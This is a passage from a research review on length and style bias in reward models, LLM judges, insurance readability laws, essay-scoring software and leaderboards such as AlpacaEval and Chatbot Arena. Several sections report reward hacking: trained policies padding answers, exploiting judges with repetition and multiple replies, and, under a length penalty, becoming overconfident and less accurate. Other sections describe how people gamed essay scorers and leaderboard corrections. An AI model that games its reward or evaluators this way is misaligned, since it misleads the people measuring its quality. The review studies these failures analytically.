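| Standard deviation of sentence length | 12.6 | 6.4 | 14.8 | 12.2 |
| Characters per word | 4.28 | 4.31 | 4.05 | 4.11 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
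| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

With the judge alone, the average sentence doubled in length, ending up ten words longer than the human average. The Automated Readability Index, calculated from average sentence and word lengths, rose from about grade 5.6 to 11.2, compared with 7.3 for the human originals. Words became slightly shorter, so longer sentences account for the entire increase. Adding the style features lowered the grade to about 7.8 without reducing the rubric score.

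Although sentence length overshot under judge-only training, the researchers who designed the training thought the writing improved overall. In a small blind comparison, they preferred the model trained with the rubric to the original model by 19 to 1. They did not report a similar comparison between the two trained models, so it is unclear whether readers would notice the correction.

The style score is also fairly lenient. Because it is an average, a single feature at its minimum lowers it by at most one-twelfth, and some features hardly changed. Question and exclamation marks went from 0.30 per 100 words to 0.32 after training, while the human figure was 1.11. The method also needs a human text for every prompt, which is easy to arrange for published novels but not for most questions people ask a chatbot.

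### Length as an unintended reward

Singhal and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Long Way to Go* that much of the improvement from training on a reward model can come from length, which most developers do not intend to reward. In the preference datasets they studied, the longer response won 56 to 63% of pairs. When they trained policies on the resulting reward models, most of the increase in reward came from longer responses. A policy they trained with length as the only reward reproduced most of the improvement over the starting model.

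That last result has two possible explanations, which could both be true. The starting model's answers may have been too short, in which case rewarding length really did improve them, or the evaluation may also have had a length bias. Either way, a higher win rate was weak evidence that the reward model had learned much about quality.

More recently, Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models penalize padding, so developers can no longer assume that a reward model favors long answers. Yet *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the exploitation of writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking. It suggests that when a reward model compresses many judgments into one number, length survives because it is easier to represent than conciseness. This explanation is plausible, but the survey does not present it as an experimental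 result.

Reward may not rise linearly with length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues found in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2026) that reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. A constant per-token penalty that is right for short answers would therefore be too harsh on a 300-token answer, because it would correct for a bonus that the last 200 tokens never received.

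### Corrections to the reward

The simplest correction is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token. Other methods try to estimate more accurately how much of the reward comes from length.

ODIN, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives the reward model two output heads. Training pushes the length head to correlate with length and the quality head to be uncorrelated with it, while the two together are trained to predict people's preferences. Developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the quality head.

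Post-hoc calibration, by Huang and colleagues (2025), leaves the reward model unchanged. It estimates the reward one would expect for a response of a given length from other responses of similar length, then subtracts this estimate:

corrected reward = reward − (expected reward at that length)

The method of Zhao and colleagues, called FiMi-RM, uses a small neural network to learn the length curve. The network sees only the number of tokens and tries to produce values that correlate with the reward. The researchers then train the reward model further to minimize

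(preference loss) + |correlation between the reward and the network's prediction|

They alternate between the two models every eight steps, so that the network can keep finding whatever length bias remains.

The table compares reward models based on Qwen2.5-7B. The first two columns show how often each one agreed with the human label, depending on whether people had chosen the longer or the shorter response. The researchers then used each reward model in two ways: to pick the best of eight responses, and to relabel 8,000 preference pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy directly on pairs. The win rates are against the starting model, with a statistical correction for length:

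| Reward model | Longer chosen (%) | Shorter chosen (%) | Best-of-8 win rate (%) | Tokens | DPO win rate (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 80.7 | 56.9 | 68.3 | 148 | 58.6 | 254 |
| Length penalty | 79.8 | 59.0 | 69.2 | 144 | 57.7 | 227 |
| ODIN | 78.6 | 59.5 | 71.4 | 115 | 58.9 | 244 |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6 | 65.7 | 72.6 | 125 | 62.2 | 174 |

FiMi-RM did best on both win rates, although its lead over ODIN in best-of-8 selection was only 1.2 points and could easily be chance. The DPO result is more convincing. The policy trained with FiMi-RM gave responses almost a third shorter than the policy trained with the uncorrected reward model, yet its win rate before adjusting for length was also higher, at 67.3% compared with 61.7%. Any preference the GPT-4 judge had for longer answers would have worked against FiMi-RM. Results were similar with Gemma2-9B, but the gain under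 DPO was only about two points.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that readers often have good reason to prefer longer, more detailed responses. A curve fitted to length alone removes this justified part of the reward along with the bias. The same curve also applies whether the prompt requests a one-word answer or an essay. In ALBM, Bu and colleagues (2025) address this by analyzing the prompt and adjusting the reward accordingly. This is sensible, since the right length depends on the request, but it adds another model that can be wrong about the prompt.

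### Corrections that fail in best-of-N

Fein and colleagues found that a correction can remove the overall correlation between reward and length but still leave one among answers to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point each to two answers to a simple question, with 100 and 200 words, and 5 points each to two answers to a harder one, with 500 and 600 words. It has no preference for length within either pair. But a straight line fitted to all four scores rises by about 0.94 points per 100 words, and subtracting that line makes the model prefer the shorter answer in both pairs.

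*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with post-hoc calibration, which it tested on five reward models. On open-ended prompts, calibration almost eliminated the overall correlation between reward and length. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four newer models favored shorter answers after calibration, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. On grade-school math problems, all five models favored longer answers after calibration, and the correlation was stronger than before in the four newer ones.

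The calibration had mixed effects on the selected responses. On open-ended prompts, the length-corrected win rate fell in two cases and rose in two others, while accuracy on the math problems dropped by 3.6 points in one case. A developer who looked only at the overall correlation would have counted all of these cases as successes.

### A length penalty during reinforcement learning

Lamparth and colleagues also trained policies with a simple length penalty:

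reward = (reward model's score) − λ × (tokens / 100)

The policy was a three-billion-parameter Llama model and the reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They tried λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. The table compares the runs without a penalty and those with the strongest one:

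| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

In the third row, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The responses became shorter, as intended, but the policy also became more confident and less accurate. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed the problem. The policies trained with λ = 0 stayed at the starting model's level on confidence and trivia, which is good evidence that the penalty, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the damage.

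Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and argue that the penalty redirected optimization from length to confidence. A phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" adds tokens, and the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested gave lower scores to correct answers that contained it. Dropping such phrases therefore reduces the penalty and may also raise the score.

This explains the higher confidence better than it explains the lower accuracy. Accuracy may have fallen because shorter responses left less room for reasoning before the final answer, which would matter less on a multiple-choice test. The experiment does not separate these explanations. Prompting the original model for shorter answers could help, by showing whether its accuracy drops by as much.

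The penalty was also strong. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a difference of 8 points corresponds to odds of about 3,000 to 1, so at λ = 8 an answer had to be far better to make up for another 100 tokens. The Skywork reward models that Fein and colleagues tested already penalized padding in math solutions, so there may have been little length bias to remove. The experiment is convincing evidence that a length penalty can cause harm that shows up only in other measures, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when a developer carefully corrects a reward model that does favor long answers.

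When training rewards or penalizes length, the other behaviors that change will depend on what correlates with length. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the training runs. They also prove that scores on a fixed audit set cannot reliably reveal such shifts in behavior.

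### Policies trained against LLM judges

Developers increasingly use an LLM judge in place of a reward model, especially for tasks without a checkable answer, but policies learn to exploit these judges too. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a policy learned to write the next turn of a conversation, and a three-billion-parameter Qwen model judged its attempts. The policy produced implausibly long monologues, repeated earlier turns and used parentheses to offer several possible replies at once. The researchers added a length-based reward, but the policy found other exploits. All of these exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training.

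A stronger judge may still reward length. In *RLAR* (2026), policies trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote responses 30% longer than policies whose reward came partly from fixed rules. The paper takes this as confirmation that the judge has a verbosity bias. But the rules could also have shortened the other policies' responses, and the comparison does not show whether the extra text was useful.

Judges that reason before scoring may help. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared policies trained on small judges with and without reasoning, and had a much larger model evaluate the results. All the policies eventually got very high scores from the judges they were trained on. In the larger model's evaluation, the policies trained on judges without reasoning ended up very poor, while those trained on reasoning judges peaked higher and then declined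 more slowly.

Another approach is to add penalties as problems appear. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists the penalties its system introduced while training a model to write stories. One penalizes stories well over 2,000 words with extra scenes and epilogues. A later one, with the same name, penalizes stories over 2,500 words that continue long after their natural end. The second penalty suggests that the first did not fully solve the problem.

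Li and colleagues asked models to write a missing section of a scientific paper. Without a word limit, the models wrote sections up to two or three times as long as the human originals, and the extra length tended to raise their scores, so the researchers specified the original's length in the task. Even then, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, asked only which section was better, preferred the model's version to the expert's in 63.5 to 84.6% of cases. Length cannot explain much of that preference, so controlling it does not make a judge agree with experts.

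### What training does to sentences

Researchers can attribute a change in style to the reward only if they keep the rest of the training the same. Comparing a base model with the chatbot built from it does not isolate the reward's effect, because the chatbot has usually also learned from example answers that people wrote or selected. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) attributes chatbots' headings, lists and bold text to evaluators who prefer organized prose, and suggests that the same preference may increase the use of em dashes. The paper offers this explanation, which may well be right, as background and does not measure the effect of the reward separately.

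Sentence length can change a great deal even when nobody rewards it. *Creative Priming* (2026) compared three methods of training an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model to give more unusual responses. The original model averaged 12.9 words per sentence. After training, it averaged 5.4, 11.4 or 20.9, depending on the method. The method that produced the longest sentences produced shorter responses than the original model's, so a length penalty on the whole response would not necessarily keep sentences short.

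Selecting stories with a reward model can also affect how much sentence length varies. *StoryAlign* (2026) found that the stories its reward model chose contained very short and very long sentences more often than the human reference stories did. The paper suggests that the reward model had learned to associate uneven sentence length with human writing, and therefore with quality, but did not test this by changing the sentences.

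The story experiment by Li and colleagues comes closest to isolating a judge's effect on sentence length, because the same model's sentences averaged 13.4 words before training and 27.1 after. The change must have come from training on the judge's scores, but the judge may not have favored long sentences themselves. It scored continuations of literary novels, and the policy may have exaggerated an old-fashioned style that the rubric rewarded for other reasons. Having the judge score rewritten pairs that differ only in where the sentences end could also settle whether it favors long sentences.

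## Readability rules and essay-scoring machines in public use

Insurers, textbook publishers and students have had to write text that meets a formula. Unlike a language model in training, they can read the rule and decide how to meet it, they usually have other reasons to write well, and they have had decades to adapt.

### Minimum scores for insurance policies

In 1978 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts model laws for US states to adopt, proposed a minimum Flesch Reading Ease score of 40 for life and health insurance policies. Many states now have rules of this kind. In *Don't Tell Me to Read My Policy*, Bach, Cude and colleagues (2025) count 212 state insurance laws on readability. Of these, 99 require a formula score or accept one as an option, and 91 require something like "plain language" without defining it.

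The minimum Flesch score varies by state. According to NAIC's *Readability Requirements* (2025), Hawaii and Indiana require 40, Connecticut and Florida 45, and Colorado 50 for car insurance, while Alabama, Idaho and Illinois have no such provision. New York's law, as published on FindLaw, requires 45. These minimums are all low, since Flesch put the threshold for plain English at 60.

The counting rules make the minimum easier still to reach. Under the West Virginia Legislature's *Minimum policy language simplification standards*, which date from 1981, a semicolon or colon ends a sentence just as a period does. Suppose a sentence has 60 words, 1.6 syllables per word, and two semicolons that divide it evenly. If only the period counts, its score is

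206.835 − 1.015 × 60 − 84.6 × 1.6 ≈ 11

If the semicolons count too, the average length is 20 words and the score is

206.835 − 1.015 × 20 − 84.6 × 1.6 ≈ 51

The sentence's score rises from far below West Virginia's minimum of 40 to well above it, with no change in wording. The rule has some basis, because a list with semicolons is easier to follow than 60 words of continuous prose. But an insurer can also gain 40 points by replacing commas with semicolons, which would help readers much less.

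Insurers may also leave certain words out of the count, including medical terms, wording that other laws require, and any word the policy defines. A definition helps a reader who can find it, but Bach and colleagues describe a California homeowners policy of 91 pages and 32,365 words that defines "dwelling" on page 16 and replaces the definition on page 82, without a page reference. A statement that the policy excludes flood damage comes on the last page. Reading Ease does not depend on a document's length or the order of its parts, so moving the flood exclusion to the first page would not improve the score.

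An officer of the insurer certifies the score, and the state's insurance commissioner can ask for evidence. In New York, the regulator can also accept a lower score if the policy is understandable anyway or its type justifies an exception. These exceptions are sensible, but they reduce the uniformity that makes a numerical rule attractive.

### The case for a number

A formula takes almost no effort to apply, and it gives every insurer the same target. A regulator can reject a document that falls short without arguing about style. Other approaches legislators have tried are harder to enforce. The Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act of 1975 required certain product warranties to use simple and readily understood language, but set no score. When Michael Wisdom examined about 37 warranties in 1979, most were written at college level or above, and two-thirds were less readable than the versions they had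 replaced.

Judging plain language without a formula can also give unstable results. The Center for Plain Language, a nonprofit, grades US federal agencies on how well they follow a 2010 law on plain writing. It gave the Department of the Interior a B one year, an F the next and an A the year after. The grades seem to have depended heavily on which documents the graders saw and who the graders were, though the department's writing may really have changed that much.

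Anderson and Davison, who criticized readability formulas, acknowledged in 1986 that there was no widely accepted alternative. Publishers could test a text on a sample of readers or ask experienced readers to judge it, but both cost far more than counting syllables. Requiring a minimum score at least forced insurers to look again at documents that few customers could read. Many of the laws also required larger type, clear headings and a table of contents, which may have helped readers more than the score did.

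Insurance Journal (2019), a trade publication, objected that the biggest problem with readability laws is that they do not address the content of insurance policies. Bach and colleagues reproduce an example from a presentation by Brenda Cude, a consumer economist, in which rewriting a clause raises its readability score but changes its meaning. The original clause scores 45, so it would just meet the minimum in Florida. It excludes certain losses even if another cause contributed "concurrently or in any sequence." The simpler version scores 61 and is much easier to read, but it mentions only other factors that contribute "at the same time or after," leaving out causes that came before. That omission could matter a great deal in a dispute over a claim.

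Cude nevertheless recommended that regulators adopt an eighth-grade standard. This is reasonable if someone who knows insurance law also checks the rewrite, but relying on the score alone is dangerous.

### What happens when homeowners read the policy

In *Read but Not Understood?*, Schwarcz, Cude and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understand the wording of the most common standard homeowners policy. They described several losses to 2,440 American homeowners and asked whether insurance would cover each one. About 60% of them saw the relevant passage from the policy, and the others answered from what they already knew.

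The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Loss | Does the policy cover it? | Without the text (%) | With the text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake damage | No | 39.1 | 72.6 |
| Fire started by an earthquake | Yes | 62.0 | 37.1 |
| Fall by a customer of a home business | No | 47.9 | 63.6 |
| Fall by a guest at a social gathering | Yes | 52.3 | 65.7 |
| Deck collapse, termites unknown to owner | No | 39.0 | 20.2 |
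| Deck collapse, termites known to owner | No | 58.8 | 59.8 |
| Electrical fire | Yes | 53.0 | 20.7 |

Reading the text helped in three cases, made no real difference in one and hurt in three. The earthquake passage shows a likely reason. It excludes damage from earthquakes but restores coverage for a fire that results from one. People who read it were much more likely to realize that the insurer would not pay for the earthquake damage, but much less likely to realize that it would pay for the fire.

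Schwarcz and colleagues speculate that many participants stopped reading, or stopped reading carefully, once they thought they had found the answer. The researchers had made the same mistake themselves when they first classified the deck collapse with unknown termites as covered, and they changed their minds only after AI models pointed to a later clause. For that case, the share of participants who were very or extremely confident rose from 31.6% without the text to 56.9% with it, while accuracy fell by almost half.

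A readability formula cannot detect this problem, because the problem comes from the order in which the passage grants and removes coverage. The earthquake passage even includes the opening sentence of the clause that scores 45. But the experiment cannot show that the laws failed, because it compared the text with no text at all, rather than an insurance policy that meets a minimum score with one that does not. The wording might have been worse without the laws.

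Other studies that Schwarcz and colleagues review come closer to that comparison. Conklin, Hyde and Parente (2019) found no correlation between the readability scores of travel insurance contracts and how well people understood them, possibly because all the contracts had high scores. Masson and Waldron (1994) rewrote contracts in plain language, and their best-performing readers answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly, compared with half for the originals. Better drafting can evidently help, but this result does not show that a legal minimum for readability leads to better drafting.

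### Textbooks written to a grade level

*Why Readability Formulas Fail* (Bruce, Rubin and Starr, 1981) reports that some states would consider a reading series for schools only if it met certain formula criteria, so a book's grade level could decide whether a state bought it. Writers then wrote to fit the formulas. Anderson and Davison describe editors who, under pressure to make a text easier, replaced hard words and split complex sentences.

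One example comes from a passage about forest fires in a series of school reading materials. In the original, a tree "will heal its own wounds by growing new bark" over the burned part. The adapted version ended the sentence after "wounds" and began a new one with "It will grow new bark." By a dictionary count of syllables, the change lowers the Flesch–Kincaid grade from about 8.3 to 3.3, although the vocabulary is practically the same. But the child now has to work out that growing bark is how the tree heals.

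Bruce and colleagues cite a 1980 study by Alice Davison and others, which concluded that such adaptations were ineffective and often made the text harder. Removing a single connection probably does little damage, but an editor who keeps removing words like "by" and "because" throughout a book leaves the reader to work out much of the reasoning.

Bruce and colleagues also list the conditions under which a readability formula is valid. One is that the text is "honestly written," meaning its writer was trying to communicate something and not to satisfy the formula. A state that makes adoption depend on the score gives publishers a reason to violate this condition.

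### Trins and proxes

The first essay-scoring machine used the same kind of statistics to predict grades. Ellis Page, a former high school English teacher, began Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in the 1960s, hoping to relieve teachers of some of their marking. He called the qualities that a grader cares about, such as fluency and good word choice, "trins," from "intrinsic." Computers of that time could not measure trins, so Page used "proxes," or approximations, that they could count, such as commas, prepositions and the number of letters in each word. He then set the weight of each prox by regression on grades that people had given.

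With about 30 proxes, the predictions correlated at 0.71 with the average grade from several human judges, roughly as well as individual judges agreed with one another. Essay length correlated with the grades at 0.32, average word length at 0.51 and average sentence length at only 0.04. Length alone accounted for about 10% of the variation in grades, and all the proxes together for about half.

Page's terms also fit reward models, although a reward model learns its own proxes during training. Page's students had not written for the machine, so the high correlation could not show what would happen once students knew what the machine counted.

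### Essay length and e-rater

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs several large admissions tests, developed a more sophisticated program called e-rater. In 1999, e-rater began scoring essays for the GMAT, the business school admissions test, alongside a human grader. If their scores differed by more than one point on the six-point scale, a second person read the essay. ETS researchers reported that e-rater's scores were within a point of human graders' scores about nine times out of ten.

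That measure is lenient, because a program that gave every essay a 4 would be within a point of the human grade whenever that grade was 3, 4 or 5, which covers most essays. *Beyond Essay Length* (Chodorow and Burstein, 2004) examined e-rater's scores on essays from the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. The 1999 version explained little of the variation in human grades beyond what essay length could predict. A 2001 version did significantly better because it relied more on vocabulary and on whether the content fitted the topic.

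Length is a reasonable proxy for essay quality in a timed test. Students who have more to say and write fluently tend to produce more text in half an hour, and human graders may also favor longer essays. But students can add words much more easily than ideas.

### Writing to fool the machine

In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers and colleagues (2001) invited specialists to exploit such weaknesses. The specialists learned how e-rater worked, then answered essay questions from the GRE, the admissions test for graduate schools. They tried to get scores higher or lower than their essays deserved, as judged by two trained human readers. They were more successful at getting scores that were too high. One writer repeated the same few paragraphs 37 times and received a 6, the top score.

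Correlations on ordinary essays could not have revealed this weakness, because students rarely repeat a paragraph 37 times. The study also shows that ETS had good reason to keep a human grader. It doesn't show how often real applicants fooled the program, because the participants were experts who had been asked to fool it.

Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed that fooling a scoring program did not require an expert. In 2014 he and a group of students built the BABEL generator, which turns up to three keywords into a grammatical but meaningless essay full of rare words. One BABEL essay, on privacy, scored 5.4 out of 6 on a commercial scoring program that schools used for writing practice. In 2018 another got a 6 from the GRE's online practice service, which used e-rater.

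Testing companies replied that a person also reads every essay in the real GRE, so nonsense would not get through. That is a good defense of the exam, but not of practice software that grades alone. Nitin Madnani, a researcher at ETS, argued that a student who can include everything the program checks for is writing well, not gaming it. This may be true if the essay also makes sense, but BABEL's essays had those features and made no sense.

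ETS also added countermeasures that let the program flag very long, repetitive or off-topic essays and send them to a person. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) developed a further check that recognizes BABEL essays. This check helps against a known trick but does not change the scoring rule. A student who memorizes impressive sentences and fits them loosely to the question is harder to catch, because the essay looks much more like an ordinary one.

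### Language models as graders

Developers trained the older programs on essays that people had already graded. A language model can grade an essay from the rubric alone, so it doesn't have to learn the human graders' habits. Kundu and Barbosa (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, tested this with ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama on two sets of American school essays. In one set, eighth graders argued about whether computers are useful, and in the other, seventh graders wrote about patience.

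Both models usually gave lower scores than the human graders, and their scores agreed only weakly with the human ones. Readability measures, length and the other text statistics had no strong correlation with either set of scores. The weaker patterns differed between people and models. People tended to give higher grades to longer essays with more connecting words, regardless of spelling and grammar mistakes. The language models detected the mistakes and seemed to lower their scores for them, which is consistent with the rubric.

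This does not show that language models are free of proxies. Their scores had little to do with the human grades, and scores that are mostly noise will correlate weakly with everything, including readability. Kundu and Barbosa point out a related problem with the older programs, which can reproduce human grades closely and still have learned the wrong rule if the human graders overlooked parts of the rubric.

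Later models agree more closely with teachers. *Can AI Grade Your Essays?* (Seßler et al., 2025) compared five language models with 37 teachers on 20 German school essays. The best model, OpenAI's o1, correlated with the teachers' overall ratings at 0.74, though with only 20 essays the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. The OpenAI models did especially well on language criteria and less well on content. One would expect this pattern from a grader that judges a text partly by its surface, but it could also arise because teachers agree less among themselves about content.

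Some old tricks for raising scores no longer work on at least some systems. In the 2026 study of an automated scoring system built on a language model, pasting a response in twice lowered the average score. But a grader that penalizes such crude repetition may still reward an extra paragraph that sounds new but adds no substance.

A weak link with readability in children's essays may also not hold for other kinds of writing. When Kousha and Thelwall had ChatGPT assess research articles, it favored abstracts with a higher reading grade level in far more fields than the experts did. Long words and sentences may be better signs of expertise in a scientific abstract than in a seventh grader's story. A school that wants to use a language model for grading should therefore test the model on its own students' essays, including some that the school has deliberately padded.

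### Measuring the harm

The textbook editors and the writers in the e-rater study clearly adapted to the rule they faced. Insurers plausibly do too, but this is poorly documented. Researchers could look for evidence by plotting the scores of all the policies that insurers have filed with regulators. If insurers adapt to the rule, many scores should lie just above 40 or 45 and few just below. But this pattern would not show whether customers understood less as a result.

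To measure the harm, one needs to know what people would have written without the rule. For insurance, comparing states with and without a minimum score may not show this, because many insurers base their homeowners policies on the same national form. Customers in Illinois probably read much the same wording as customers in Indiana. Comparing documents from before and after a law is also difficult, because type size and layout often changed at the same time as the score.

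Essay scoring would be easier to study because researchers could randomly assign classes to practice with either a scoring program or human graders. The program and a new set of readers, who do not know which class wrote each essay, would then score the final essays. If the first group had learned mainly how to raise the program's scores, its advantage would be larger in those scores than in the readers' scores.

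## Leaderboards that rank language models

Many people compare language models by their leaderboard rank, so chatbot developers also have a reason to raise their scores. Some leaderboards use an LLM judge and others use public votes. Longer answers tended to win on both kinds, and the operators tried to correct for this statistically.

### AlpacaEval and verbosity prompts

AlpacaEval, a popular automatic leaderboard in 2023 and 2024, is now mainly of historical interest because the models on it are several generations old. In its second version, a model answers 805 fixed instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a baseline answer from GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the average probability the judge gives to the model's answer being better. The designers randomized the order of the two answers but did not control for length, because people in their data also tended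 to prefer longer answers.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily a developer could exploit this. They told the same models either to answer in as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information. The table gives the win rates (%) before and after a correction for length:

| Model | Concise prompt | Standard prompt | Verbose prompt |
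|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |

One added sentence raised Claude 2.1's raw win rate by almost nine points, to slightly above the 23.6% that the leaderboard listed for an ordinary GPT-4 entry.

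The correction comes from a regression that predicts the judge's verdict on each instruction x:

p = σ( (θₘ − θ_b) + φₘ × tanh(d/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ )

In this formula, m is the model, b is the baseline, and d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's. Dividing d by its standard deviation, s, puts it on a common scale. The θ terms represent general quality, γₓ the difficulty of the instruction, and the ψ terms how strongly each model's results depend on that difficulty. The coefficient φₘ measures how much extra length helps model m. The tanh function makes the effect level off, so a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and two as 0.96.

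To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference d to zero and average the predicted probabilities. Suppose the length coefficient φₘ is 0.8, an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the other terms add up to −0.5. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61, and the predicted probability of winning is σ(−0.5 + 0.61), or 53%. Setting d to zero removes the length term and lowers the probability to σ(−0.5), or 38%.

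The correction changed the order of the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose by 20 places. A Mistral model that used best-of-16 sampling averaged 2,616 characters and fell by eight places, as its win rate dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. Open models that had gone through preference training lost the most, which is consistent with their developers having exploited the judge's length bias, intentionally or not.

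Even after the correction, some models scored higher when they were more verbose. Claude 2.1 gained five points from the verbose prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo lost eight from the concise one. Some of this difference may be justified, because a model that tries to be brief can leave out things the user needed. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a single model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested.

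Correcting for length with a regression can also create a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping in full only those that were much better than the baseline's and similar in length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length. Penalizing large values of the length coefficient φₘ reduced the figure to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

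### Agreement across models and across answers

Length control raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. This correlation compares the ranks of 38 models, so it doesn't measure how often the judge and a person agree about a single answer. The improvement is also somewhat uncertain (p = 0.07).

Agreement on single answers is much lower. AlpacaEval's documentation compares judges with people on about 650 instructions, each with four human verdicts. The original GPT-4 judge agreed with the human majority 69.2% of the time, and one person agreed with the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time. A rule that always picked the longer answer reached 62.2%, only 3.5 percentage points below the figure for one person.

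In a comparison of nine models, the GPT-4 judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking, while the length rule's ranking had a correlation of 0.27. Averaging over many instructions inflates correlations, as averaging over whole school grades did for readability formulas. Over 805 instructions, random errors in the verdicts mostly cancel out and change a win rate by only about two percentage points, but length bias remains because a wordy model tends to be wordy on most instructions.

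Agreement also falls when the models are closer in ability. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started Chatbot Arena, compared the rankings of 20 top models and found a correlation of 0.91 for length-controlled AlpacaEval. LMSYS was introducing a competing benchmark, which reached 0.94, but a lower correlation is to be expected over a narrower range of ability.

Matching the public's ranking is a limited goal, since voters may reward style too. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a study of benchmarks that use LLM judges, found that the judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

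### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the same Bradley–Terry model that developers use to train reward models, except that each language model has one fixed rating, β. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds terms for the style of the two answers:

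P(A wins) = σ( β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ )

The four z terms represent length in tokens and the numbers of Markdown headers, bold passages and lists. LMSYS computes each as a relative difference, (A − B)/(A + B), and then standardizes it. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens therefore have a relative difference in length of only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens have one of 0.33.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249. If two models were otherwise equal, an advantage of one standard deviation in length would raise a model's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were all between 0.019 and 0.031. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, so part of the apparent effect of lists was due to length.

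The table shows how the ranks of four models changed with each type of control:

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Controlling for Markdown alone changed Claude 3 Opus's rank more than controlling for length alone did, although length has the larger coefficient. A model's change in rank also depends on how much its style differs from its rivals' and how close their ratings are.

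LMSYS acknowledged that the analysis is observational. It gave the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that explains each step is both longer and more likely to be right. The regression would attribute some of the advantage of being right to style.

The site, now called Arena, still offers style control and publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without it. The *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the search ranking switched to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model by default in August 2025, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. This suggests style control was already the default for chat.

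In May 2026, Arena used the same technique to correct for two other biases, which appeared when it turned some ordinary chats into comparisons. Voters favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Correcting for position is easy to defend because an answer's position has nothing to do with its quality, but correcting for length is harder to defend on those grounds.

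### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena differed from the one people could download. After users raised questions, Arena issued a statement on April 8, reproduced in a blog post by Willison (2025), saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." Arena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for public review, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to update its rules.

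The main problem was that leaderboard readers could take the entry's score as evidence about a different model. Meta had given some indication that the entry was unusual by including "Experimental" in its name, and optimizing a chatbot for human preference is standard practice.

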